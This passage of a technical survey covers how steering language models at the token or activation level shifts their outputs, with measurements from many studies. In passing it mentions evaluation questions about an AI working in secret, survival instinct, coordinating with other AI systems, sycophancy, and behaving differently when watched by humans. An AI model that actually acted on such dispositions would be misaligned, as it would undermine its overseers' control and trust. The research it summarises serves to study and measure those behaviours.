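Importance weighting keeps token-level steering but corrects for its bias. You generate several texts, give each a weight of ∏ Z_t, and choose one at random with probability proportional to its weight. In the digit example, 40 strings would include about ten copies of 001, ten of 010 and twenty of 100. Each copy has a weight of 1/2, 1/2 or 1/4 respectively, so each string's total weight is about 5 and the three are equally likely to be chosen, as they should be. The program already computes Z_t when it rescales, so the weights add very little computation, and most of the extra work is in generating more texts. Loula,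 LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, warn that the number of texts needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the two distributions.

Their method, sequential Monte Carlo, applies the weights while the texts are still incomplete. The program writes several texts in parallel, called particles, and repeats three steps:

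1. Extend each particle by one token, using token-level steering.
2. Multiply its weight by Z_t.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then make all the weights equal.

The program therefore copies particles with high weights and tends to drop those with low weights, so it wastes less computation on unpromising texts.

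Loula and colleagues tested these corrections with ten particles. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote database queries, a grammar mask raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, and importance weighting raised it further to 59.7%. When the task was to write formal goals for a planning program, weighting made no significant difference (8.6% without it and 8.3% with it). They describe the gains from weighting as modest. Checks that are too slow to run on every candidate token, such as simulating a plan, helped much more. The full method, with these checks and resampling, reached 41.9% on the planning task. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, on top of the computation needed to write ten texts at once.

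Accurate look-ahead would make weights unnecessary. The exact rule multiplies each candidate's steered probability by the average factor that offsets on later tokens will contribute if the model chooses that candidate. In the example with A and B, this factor is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the model should choose B two thirds of the time. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves the equivalent result for temperature. At the final token, the token-level and sequence-level probabilities are equal because no tokens follow it.

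This also explains why FUDGE would be exact with a perfect classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that the finished text will have the property, which is the look-ahead factor for a strict rule. Half of the strings that begin with 0 contain exactly one 1, compared with a quarter of those that begin with 1. Multiplying by these probabilities gives 0 a 2/3 chance of coming first, and each of the three valid strings ends up with probability 1/3.

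Adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations is impractical for a real language model, so Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model to imitate it. This model is simple enough for a computer to calculate the sum exactly. In their function-calling test, ordinary masking slowed generation by 8%, while look-ahead made it 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model. On database queries, look-ahead raised accuracy from 67.2% to 69.1% with eight particles but lowered it from 59.8% to 56.2% with one. Resampling can't correct errors when there is only one particle, so approximate look-ahead can do more harm than good in that case.

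### When the gap doesn't matter

PoEM provides the most direct evidence that token-level steering can work well despite this bias. Hamidieh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train 20 experts from a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, each to increase one simple property, such as readability or vocabulary variety. PoEM combines the experts at every token by adding weighted differences between their log-probabilities and the original model's, much as DExperts does. For each combination, the team also trained a model directly on the combined reward to check which distribution came closer to it.

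They tested three combinations at two strengths each, sampling 64 responses of up to 96 tokens for each of 16 prompts. They then used ∏ Z_t to reweight the responses towards the sequence-level distribution.

| Experts combined | Strength | KL divergence | Effective sample size | Change in reward | Token-level distance | Sequence-level distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 53% | +0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
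| 2 | 1.29 | 0.65 | 48% | −0.02 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 34% | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.48 | 20% | +0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.59 | 21% | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.72 | 11% | −0.03 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under token-level steering to its probability under sequence-level steering. A KL divergence of 2.72 means that a typical response is about 15 times as likely under token-level steering. The effective sample size is the share of responses that still count after weighting. The change in reward is in standard deviations. The last two columns give the distance to the directly trained model, where 1 is the original model's distance.

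The two distributions differ, but reweighting barely changed the reward. The sequence-level distribution was further from the trained model in all six settings, significantly so in five. Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that rescaling at every token isn't what limits PoEM here. One possible explanation is that the sequence-level formula is optimal only if training has made every expert optimal for its own reward. Real experts fall short of this, so the formula need not match the result of direct training.

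These results come from one small model, short responses and simple properties of the text. A response can become more readable at almost any point, so an early token rarely prevents that. In the digit example, by contrast, choosing 1 first determines the outcome. The gap probably matters most when a property is rare or depends on early choices.

Reweighting long texts may be impractical anyway. If every additional 96 tokens cut the effective sample size to 11% of what it was, 480 tokens would cut it to less than 0.002% of its original value. A better approximation to the sequence-level distribution may not help either. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) argues that sampling from the power distribution can give worse answers while putting more probability on correct ones. Its analysis uses the ideal distribution, so approximation errors do not explain the problem.

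### What changes with activation steering

Logit offsets assign a definite factor to every text, so they define a target distribution over whole texts. A vector added at a middle layer doesn't define one, because many sets of logit offsets would change the next-token probabilities in the same way. These sets differ by constants added to all the logits at one position, which softmax ignores. But the constants can change the total offset for each text, and therefore the distribution over whole texts. You can say that a model steered with such a vector has the wrong distribution only after choosing a target, such as the model's own distribution over polite texts.

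Activation steering can also affect later tokens through the stored keys and values. Attention computes a weighted average of the stored values, with weights that sum to 1. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the fact that this average is exactly linear in the values, so changing one stored value changes only that position's contribution. If steering shifts every stored value by the same amount and the attention weights stay fixed, the average also shifts by that amount, regardless of the text's length.

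The attention weights don't stay fixed under steering, because it also changes the keys and the queries compared with them, and softmax makes each position's weight depend on all the others. Later layers then process the altered output. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* warns that repeated additions compound, but it offers an intuition rather than a proof, and its accuracy scores don't test the claim directly. In one typical case, Llama 3.2 3B scored 74.2% on science questions with activation steering and 74.3% without it, so the effect of the additions doesn't seem to have grown out of control.

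Steering only some tokens can change the whole text. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) adds a vector only at paragraph breaks, to discourage a reasoning model from rechecking its work. On 1,319 school maths problems, this cut generated tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. These figures alone don't show how the effect reaches the rest of the answer. Later tokens depend on the stored steered states, but also on the text generated so far. If the model starts the next step of the solution instead of writing "Wait", it continues from there. Adding vectors at every token stores many more steered states, so those states could matter more in that case.

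### Feedback through the text

Each token a model chooses affects the ones that follow, so steering can have a larger or smaller effect on a whole text than on each token. Suppose that a model writes polite and blunt sentences equally often, and that steering adds 1 to the log-odds that each sentence is polite. If the sentences are independent, 73% become polite. The long-run share rises to 86% if, without steering, each sentence has a 90% chance of matching the tone of the one before, but to only 56% if it has a 90% chance of differing.

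Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, use a linear equation for this kind of carry-over. Let a(t) measure how far the activation at token t extends along the desired direction. They assume that

a(t + 1) = φ · a(t) + (1 − φ) · a₀ + g · m(t) + noise.

Here φ is the fraction that carries over from one token to the next, a₀ is the unsteered average, and g is the effect of steering one token. The term m(t) is 1 if the program steers token t and 0 otherwise. If the program steers every token, the average eventually rises by g/(1 − φ). With g = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, the rise is 1, ten times the effect of steering a single token.

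Eshraghi and colleagues use the equation to analyse a controller that steers more often when recent tokens have fallen short of a target. They prove that, if its settings stay within certain limits, the average error converges to a fixed value instead of oscillating or growing indefinitely. An integral term with a fading memory reduces the remaining error but doesn't eliminate it. The proof assumes that φ and g are constant and that φ is below 1, which rules out runaway steering in the equation. They say the proof doesn't guarantee stability for the full nonlinear process of generating text, so runaway steering hasn't been ruled out in real models.

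### How decoding changes a shift

An offset's effect on a text also depends on how the program picks tokens. If the program divides the logits by a temperature of 0.5 after adding the offset, the offset's effect on the log-odds between two tokens doubles.

With top-p sampling, a small increase in a token's offset can make its probability jump. In the earlier example, "good", "bad" and "long" have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With a top-p of 0.9, the program never chooses "long", because "good" and "bad" together account for 91%. An offset of 0.1 on "long" leaves its chance at zero, but an offset of 0.2 raises it to 11%.

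Greedy decoding has an even sharper threshold. An offset of 0.9 on "bad" doesn't change the chosen token, but an offset of 1.1 switches it from "good" to "bad" every time. The model then continues from "The film was bad", so a difference of five percentage points in one token's probability can lead to a very different review.

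## Experiments with a single answer token

Many tests of activation steering need the model to write only one token. The experimenter asks a question with two lettered options, one of which shows the behaviour in question, and reads off the logits of the two letters. One such question asks whether the model would say that it could pursue its goals better by working in secret, with (A) for "No" and (B) for "Yes". The score is

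m = z(desired letter) − z(other letter),

which is the log-odds of the desired letter against the other one.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, turned this score into a measure of how well a vector works. They steered with CAA at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. At each strength they averaged m over the test questions, and then they fitted a straight line to the seven averages by least squares. They call the slope of this line steerability. Because the strengths are symmetrical around zero, it simplifies to

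slope = Σ α·m̄(α) / Σ α²,

where m̄(α) is the average score at strength α. A slope of 2 means that each unit of strength adds about 2 to the log-odds of the desired answer, and a negative slope means that the vector works backwards. Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*.

Tan and colleagues consider free text the more important test, but it is hard to score objectively. They justify scoring only the answer letter by noting that the two letters consistently had the highest logits, and that in earlier work the rest of an answer usually agreed with its letter.

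### Why the design favours a straight line

A logit difference is more likely to respond linearly to steering than most other measurements. It leaves out softmax, which is partly why Tan and colleagues preferred it to a probability. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, every logit difference changes exactly linearly with the steering strength.

The range of strengths is also narrow, so a straight line on familiar prompts is evidence only of what Tan and colleagues call local linearity. Any smooth network shows this at small strengths, whereas the linear representation hypothesis makes a much stronger claim.

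You can fit a line to any seven points, and its slope doesn't measure how well it fits. If the score stays at 0 for negative strengths and rises by 2 per unit for positive ones, the fitted slope is 1, the same as for a score that rises by 1 per unit throughout. Even when the averages lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1, the slope can be 3 on half of the questions and −1 on the other half.

A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that the model changes its answer. If the score starts at −6 and the slope is 1, steering at a strength of 1.5 raises the probability of the desired answer only from 0.2% to 1.1%.

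A steering vector can make free text repetitive, incoherent or endless. These failures don't show up in experiments with two answer options, which measure only which letter is more likely and by how much.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues also fitted a separate line to each question, which nobody had reported doing before. They made one vector for each of 40 sets of questions, most of them written by a language model. They used the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

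In every set, the slopes varied widely and some were negative. An input with a negative slope is called anti-steerable, because steering moves the output away from the intended answer. Most slopes were close to the median on questions about accepting a new, neutral goal, but they fell into two clusters on questions about choosing a smaller reward sooner. In several sets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. A poor choice of layer doesn't explain this, because the usual layer was the best one for nearly all of the worst sets.

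Part of the variation came from which letter marked the desired answer. Some vectors worked much better when it was "B", and others when it was "A", even though Tan and colleagues had made each letter the desired answer equally often when they computed the vectors. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", steering towards "Yes" was generally easier. Balancing the examples can't stop later layers from responding differently to the vector when the letters are swapped. The usual correction for a model's bias towards one letter doesn't help either, because it adjusts the model's starting preference without changing the effect of steering. The letters explained a large share of the variation in some sets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

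A follow-up found much the same. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on 36 of these behaviours and compared the score at a strength of 1 with the unsteered score. It moved the wrong way on about a third of all inputs, and on between 3% and 50% depending on the behaviour. At 50%, the vector does no better than a coin toss at getting the direction right. (The vectors worked better for behaviours whose example pairs all differed in a similar direction, which the next section takes up.)

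Stronger steering can affect prompts that don't respond to weaker steering, but not usefully. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful change at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic, so measuring only the logit difference would have made the result look like an improvement.

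Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that a vector for "correct answers" may work backwards on some inputs because it really represents answers that the model already finds likely. The two usually coincide, because models are usually right. To separate them, the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B with a fixed vector on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, even when that answer was wrong. They also trained linear classifiers only to rank wrong answers by how likely the model found them, and these classifiers still tended to pick out correct answers on other questions.

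The model's initial preference probably doesn't fully explain the direction of steering's effect. If it did, steering would fail when the model initially prefers another answer, which is when people need it. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) raised the share of short-sighted answers from Gemma 2 9B from 24% to 98% on questions about rewards. Its vector reversed almost all of the model's choices against the short-sighted answer and left almost all of the choices in favour of it unchanged, so the initial preference can't have determined the direction of the effect there.

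### Transfer to other prompts

A vector that works for every input should also work when the prompt changes. Tan and colleagues computed vectors with an ordinary prompt, then tested them after adding a sentence to the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In some tests they also put the opposite instruction in the system prompt.

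Behaviours that were easy to steer with the ordinary prompt mostly remained easy with the altered ones. The order of the behaviours stayed similar, with a rank correlation between the two sets of slopes of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the slopes were lower on average after the change, especially in Qwen, and some vectors transferred badly. Vectors tended to transfer worse where the added sentence had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, although this relationship was weak (correlations of −0.26 and −0.46). Tan and colleagues see this as a problem because people usually want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

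Changing the subject of the questions can weaken a vector more. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, computed vectors for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) from questions about language-technology research and tested them on questions about politics, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases but was statistically clear in only nine. Among the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median vector kept 46.5% of that effect on the new subject.

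### Following the letter instead of the meaning

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked whether a vector might represent the letter of an answer rather than its meaning. In their test, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, they keep the vector fixed, reassign the letters and ask the same questions again.

Their main dataset, NormBank, describes behaviours in particular settings. Cooking on a boat, for instance, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. The model classifies each case as taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). To steer from "taboo" to "expected", they used the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of case just before the answer. This vector could equally represent "expected" minus "taboo" or "about to write C" minus "about to write A".

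Now suppose that A means "expected", B means "taboo" and C means "normal". A vector for the meaning should raise A relative to B, but a vector for the letters will still raise C relative to A.

They ran this test on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, for all three pairs of labels. The table gives the average change in log-odds, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

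| Meaning of A / B / C | Change towards the old letter | Change towards the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

You can't tell the two explanations apart using the original letter assignment. Under the other assignments, steering always multiplied the odds of the old letter by at least 20, but it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the intended label. The unsteered models were right only about half the time, though they beat chance under every assignment. The pattern also held on the cases they classified correctly under all six assignments.

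Further controls changed the order of the rows and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the letter more than its position. It also carried over to the corresponding new symbols, but more weakly. In Mistral, it fell from 4.7 with the original letters to 1.0 with X, Y and Z and 0.3 with digits.

Inference-time intervention, which steers attention heads, also favoured the old letters in the three models where it had worked with the original ones. But Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter when Gao and colleagues averaged over all the symbols and row orders, and also on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, OK or good, the average over the four models favoured the meaning under every reassignment.

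This undermines earlier results with CAA less than the table suggests, because Gao and colleagues computed their main vectors with a fixed assignment of letters, whereas the usual recipe balances them. When they tested the published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal in Llama 2 with the letters swapped, the effect was 0.94 to 1.10 times the original. Balancing also helped on NormBank. When they averaged the vectors from all six assignments and rescaled the result to the original length, the new vector followed the meaning more than the letter in three of the four models. Its effect in the original format was 1.3, compared with 4.6 for the original vector, so much of the original gain probably came from the letters.

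The other reason is the layer, since the main test steered three quarters of the way through each model. Raj found that the best layers for CAA were between 35% and 52% of the way through in three models, and between 63% and 70% in Qwen2.5. When Gao and colleagues steered halfway through with vectors of equal length, the average effect on the difference between the two options' probabilities was about 0.13 towards the intended label and 0.07 towards the old letter. At three quarters, the effects were −0.02 and 0.22. Late in the network, the model has presumably begun to turn its judgement into a letter. Most of the tests on Social Chemistry 101 used earlier layers, which may be why the meaning had more effect than the letter there, but those tests also differed in task, steering strength and prompts.

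### Fixing the settings before the test

Experimenters can also make steering look better than it is by picking the best layer and strength on the same questions they use to report results. Raj guarded against this by freezing every setting before the final test. The study covers seven behaviours (sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, accepting correction, survival instinct, preferring early rewards and coordinating with other AI systems) in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

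For each model and behaviour, the procedure has three steps:

1. Choose the layer where steering changes the answers most on a validation set.
2. At that layer, choose the strength between −2 and 2 that changes the behaviour most without lowering accuracy too much on any of three general tests (MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag).
3. Freeze both choices and repeat the measurements on new questions.

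A steering strength qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of loss. If no strength qualifies, the procedure leaves the model unsteered.

The effects on behaviour were very similar on the validation questions and on new ones. Over 109 settings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.945, and the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. Damage to general accuracy was much harder to predict.

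| Accuracy budget | Combinations with a usable strength (of 56) | Effect on behaviour confirmed | Both effect and budget confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | not given | 43 | 76.8% |

The 56 combinations cover four models, seven behaviours and two directions. At the tightest budget, only 9 of them (16%) produced steering that passed both tests. This figure partly reflects the size of the tests. For example, if a vector changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, it does no harm on average, but the confidence interval still extends to about −1 point. Raj acknowledges that the low figure may be due to this uncertainty rather than to real damage.

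Staying within the budget on three tests doesn't protect other abilities. With the settings for a 3-point budget, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average. However, each setting was tested on only 64 problems, and only 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear decrease. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. Steering seems to harm multi-step answers and longer passages more than choices between a few options.

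Raj also checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have changed the answers. For each of the 109 settings, the study compared CAA with three sets of 20 control vectors: random vectors of equal length, vectors that disrupt unrelated prompts as much as CAA does, and vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled. The average effect of each kind of control was close to zero. CAA beat at least 19 of the 20 controls in 105 settings for the equal-length vectors, 92 for the equally disruptive vectors and 79 for the shuffled-label vectors. The direction of a CAA vector therefore matters, not just its size. The shuffled-label vectors were the hardest to beat, probably because shuffling can leave more than half the labels correct by chance, so that the vector keeps some of the real direction, which rescaling then amplifies.

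A full search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 steered runs for every behaviour, so Hundia and colleagues looked for a way to choose the layer with less computation. They rank the layers by how well the vector separates its own training examples. Their index, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages along the vector, divided by the groups' standard deviation. In the earlier politeness example, with averages of 3 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, d′ would be 4. Computing it takes no extra runs because the experimenter already has the activations.

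Across five behaviours and three models, steering only at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search, using 5 runs. Trying the top three layers by d′ achieved 97%, using 15 runs. The experimenter still has to choose the strength on validation questions, since d′ doesn't predict it. Choosing layers by d′ worked worst for hallucination. In Gemma 2 9B, the top three layers raised the share of hallucinated answers from 32% to 76%, while the best layer in the full search raised it to 96%. With only 50 test questions for each behaviour, small differences could be due to chance.

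### What this means for the five assumptions

The strongest evidence from this design is for proportionality, at least at small strengths. Gao and colleagues computed how sensitive each prompt's logit differences were to small changes in the activation, and used this to predict the effect of the whole vector. The predictions explained about 90% of the variance in the actual effects at strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, and 68% at 0.8. Even at 0.8, the predicted effects were about the right size overall, so most of the error was in individual prompts. Because each prediction used that prompt's own sensitivity, the result shows that each prompt's response is nearly linear at first, but it does not show whether the slope is the same across prompts.

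The slopes of individual questions show that a fixed vector doesn't work for every input, even on questions of exactly the kind used to produce it. It shifts the output the wrong way for a third of inputs.

It is less clear whether a single direction represents the property. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of training prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a completed answer. All seven worked about equally well on average, but the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.86 to 0.07, which is nearly perpendicular. The property may take up several directions, or the vectors may share a small component that changes the behaviour while the rest of each vector has no effect.

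A result from Gao and colleagues makes the second explanation plausible. They split their vectors into a part that affects the choice of letter and a remainder. The first part accounted for 15% of the squared length and 96% of the effect on the old letters. Two vectors that shared only such a part would have a cosine similarity of 0.15. So a test that counts letters can show that a direction works, but not that it is the only one that does.

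There is little evidence on whether the effects of offsets add together. The separate effects of those two parts summed to 97% of the whole vector's effect, but this is a weak test because one part had almost no effect. Raj steered with one behaviour's vector while measuring the other six. With vectors a fifth as long as the average residual stream, answers about the other behaviours changed by an average of 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the model's depth, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested. Interference was therefore greatest close to the depth where CAA works best in most of these models. None of these experiments steered towards two behaviours at once, although two-option questions would suit such a test well.

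Questions with a single answer token can't test whether a shift carries over to a whole text, so two of the studies added free text. Gao and colleagues gave the published CAA vectors for Llama 2 to three AI judges, whose scores agreed closely with human ones. Steering towards refusal had a large effect on the letters but none on how often the model refused in free text. Steering towards sycophancy did the opposite: it had no positive effect on the letters, but it raised the judges' score by 1.1 points out of 10. (The free-text tests used twice the strength, so the sizes aren't comparable.)

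Raj tested the frozen settings for the 3-point budget on 24 open questions per behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 without information about how the model had been steered.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Hallucination rose by the same amount whether the vector pointed towards it or away from it, as you would expect if the disturbance itself made the models less accurate. Nobody checked this judge against human ratings, and there were only 24 questions. However, the same hallucination vectors had moved answers in the intended direction in 7 of 8 cases on new two-option questions about common misconceptions, so the difference seems to depend more on the kind of answer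 than on the subject. In Llama 3.1, steering also produced 12 answers that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

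## Measurements of activations: can success be predicted?

A fixed vector can shift most answers for one behaviour and do no better than chance for another. People usually find out whether a vector works by steering the model and scoring its outputs. But anyone who builds a mean-difference vector already has activations from hundreds of examples. If you could use these to predict where the vector will work, you could rule out the other behaviours and layers before generating any text, and perhaps learn why steering fails there.

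### Agreement and separation

Braun looked for such signs in the tests of Llama 2 7B on 36 behaviours. For each behaviour, 250 pairs of examples gave 250 activation differences Δ, and their average is the CAA vector s. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and this vector:

agreement = (1/N) Σ cos(Δᵢ, s).

Where agreement was higher, steering had a larger average effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way. Both rank correlations were statistically significant.

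Differences that point in many directions partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector short. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, agreement would equal the inverse of this ratio, which is about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and under 0.25 for the least steerable.

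Braun added each vector at its natural length, so behaviours with low agreement also got a weaker push, which alone would make the average effect smaller. But a weaker push wouldn't normally reverse the effect, so the link between low agreement and anti-steerable inputs is better evidence that direction matters.

The other predictor was separation, measured with d′, the index that Hundia and colleagues used to rank layers. Steering worked worse where the activations for the two answers overlapped along the vector. But even for a behaviour that was hard to steer, a linear classifier could find a different line along which the two groups didn't overlap. A property can therefore be easy to detect in the activations but hard to steer with the mean difference.

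*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* extends this to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. Its best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖s‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones).

Unlike d′, the SNR counts variation in every direction. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the polite and impolite averages were 4 apart. If both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 4 and the SNR is 16/4 = 4. If the topic coordinate has a standard deviation of 3 instead, d′ is still 4, but the SNR falls to 0.8.

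The outcome was the slope of the logit difference between the answer letters as steering strength increased. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, its correlation with the SNR was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Directional agreement predicted the slope almost as well (0.63 to 0.82). A more elaborate measure of how separable the two sets of activations are did worse (0.47 to 0.76), and the number of dimensions the differences occupy was a poor predictor (0.16 to 0.39).

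The SNR's correlation was still 0.74 after the analysis removed differences between datasets or, separately, between layers. (The rank correlations were 0.56 and 0.72.) Neither easy datasets nor good layers alone can therefore fully explain it. The length of s is still a problem, because the slope is the effect per multiple of s, and a longer s raises both the slope and the SNR.

### Why a study of 50 behaviours found no link

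Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirates, capital letters and Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the resulting texts. The correlation between separation and the average score was −0.045, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a true correlation of 0.7 is unlikely.

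Bas and Novak, however, use "separation" differently. In one place they describe it as the size of the difference between the positive and negative activations, and in another as the gap between the trait scores of the example texts. Neither definition accounts for how much the activations vary. Two behaviours could each have average positive and negative activations that are 4 apart, but with a standard deviation of 1 for one behaviour and 8 for the other. Their separation would be equal by the first definition, but d′ would be 4 and 0.5.

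Bas and Novak also used a different outcome, the score itself rather than its change from unsteered text, so a behaviour that the model shows anyway would score well even if the vector did nothing. They steered every behaviour at layer 15. Many of the texts seem to have been steered too strongly, since their average coherence was 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting.

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) help narrow down the explanation in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*. They also scored free text and built their vectors in a similar way, but they measured direction instead of size and searched for the best layer and strength for each concept. They tested 20 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they combined five pairs of opposing instructions with 100 questions, giving 500 activation differences per layer.

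These differences can disagree because the five pairs of instructions suggest different directions for the same question, or because the direction changes from one question to the next. Robertson and colleagues call their measure of the changing direction granularity:

granularity = average similarity within a question / average similarity overall.

If the similarity is 0.8 within a question but only 0.2 between questions, granularity is about 4, and the average vector suits few questions well. Concepts with higher granularity scored lower even at the best settings found (correlation −0.46), and good settings took longer to find.

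| Study | Measured in advance | Outcome | Layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun | Agreement and d′ | Answer letters | Fixed | Significant |
| *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* | SNR | Answer letters | Every layer tested | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Bas and Novak | Size of the difference, or gap in trait scores | Judged text | Fixed | −0.045 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Granularity | Judged text | Searched | −0.46 |

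Free text alone can't explain the conflict, because Robertson and colleagues found a link using free text. It may explain part of the conflict, since a correlation of −0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variance, while the correlations for answer letters account for half or more. Nobody seems to have computed d′ or agreement for the 50 behaviours, which would be the simplest way to settle the question.

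Agreement was more useful for choosing layers. When Robertson and colleagues searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement at the end of the prompt, they needed an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7 to get within 5% of the best score found, and the final scores hardly changed. The restriction noticeably lowered the score in 8 of 60 cases, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case.

### Reading the answer from a middle layer

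Another predictor uses the logit lens instead of a measure of separation. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a middle layer's activations to show which token the model would choose if it stopped there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured the share of prompts for which that token was the correct answer.

The main test used 24 families of questions, each with two possible single-token answers. Billa calculated the mean difference in activations between prompts with a given answer and prompts without it, then added this difference to the prompts without it to steer them towards that answer. In five models, the rank correlation between a family's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer and the largest increase in the answer's probability from steering was between 0.86 and 0.91.

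The proposed explanation is that a vector works if it aligns with the output, meaning that normalisation and unembedding, applied to the vector itself, give the target token a high logit. This is the last-layer algebra from the theory of activation steering, so it should hold best when few layers remain after the vector is added. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens showed no correct answers before layer 18 in any of the five broader families that Billa examined layer by layer. Adding a vector for "Paris" at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France", while adding one at layer 13 had no effect.

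A trained classifier could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) describes the same gap between decoding and steering for the mistakes of medical language models.

Billa's correlations are inflated by families with a logit-lens accuracy of zero, which had almost no steering effect and so were easy to predict. Among families above 10% accuracy, the correlation was about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but at least 0.84 in three other models. Across families that differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero.

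The logit lens also mispredicted some individual cases. For gender, it was right half the time, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. Billa says there was little room for improvement because the probability was already about 0.4, but it could still have more than doubled. For geography, steering at the layer with the highest logit-lens accuracy had only 0.1% of the effect of steering three layers earlier.

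### Steering where the logit lens shows nothing

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, expected steering to fail wherever the logit lens failed, and found almost the opposite. Nadaf made vectors for tasks such as naming a country's capital, forming a plural or giving a word's first letter. Each vector is the average activation on prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average on prompts without any. This method is simpler than Todd and colleagues' function vectors, which use selected attention heads. The study covers 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, 72 combinations in all.

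Steering counted as successful if more than 10% of the model's answers were correct. The logit lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, it ranked the correct token among the top ten for more than 10% of unsteered prompts.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't show the answer | 10 | 1 |

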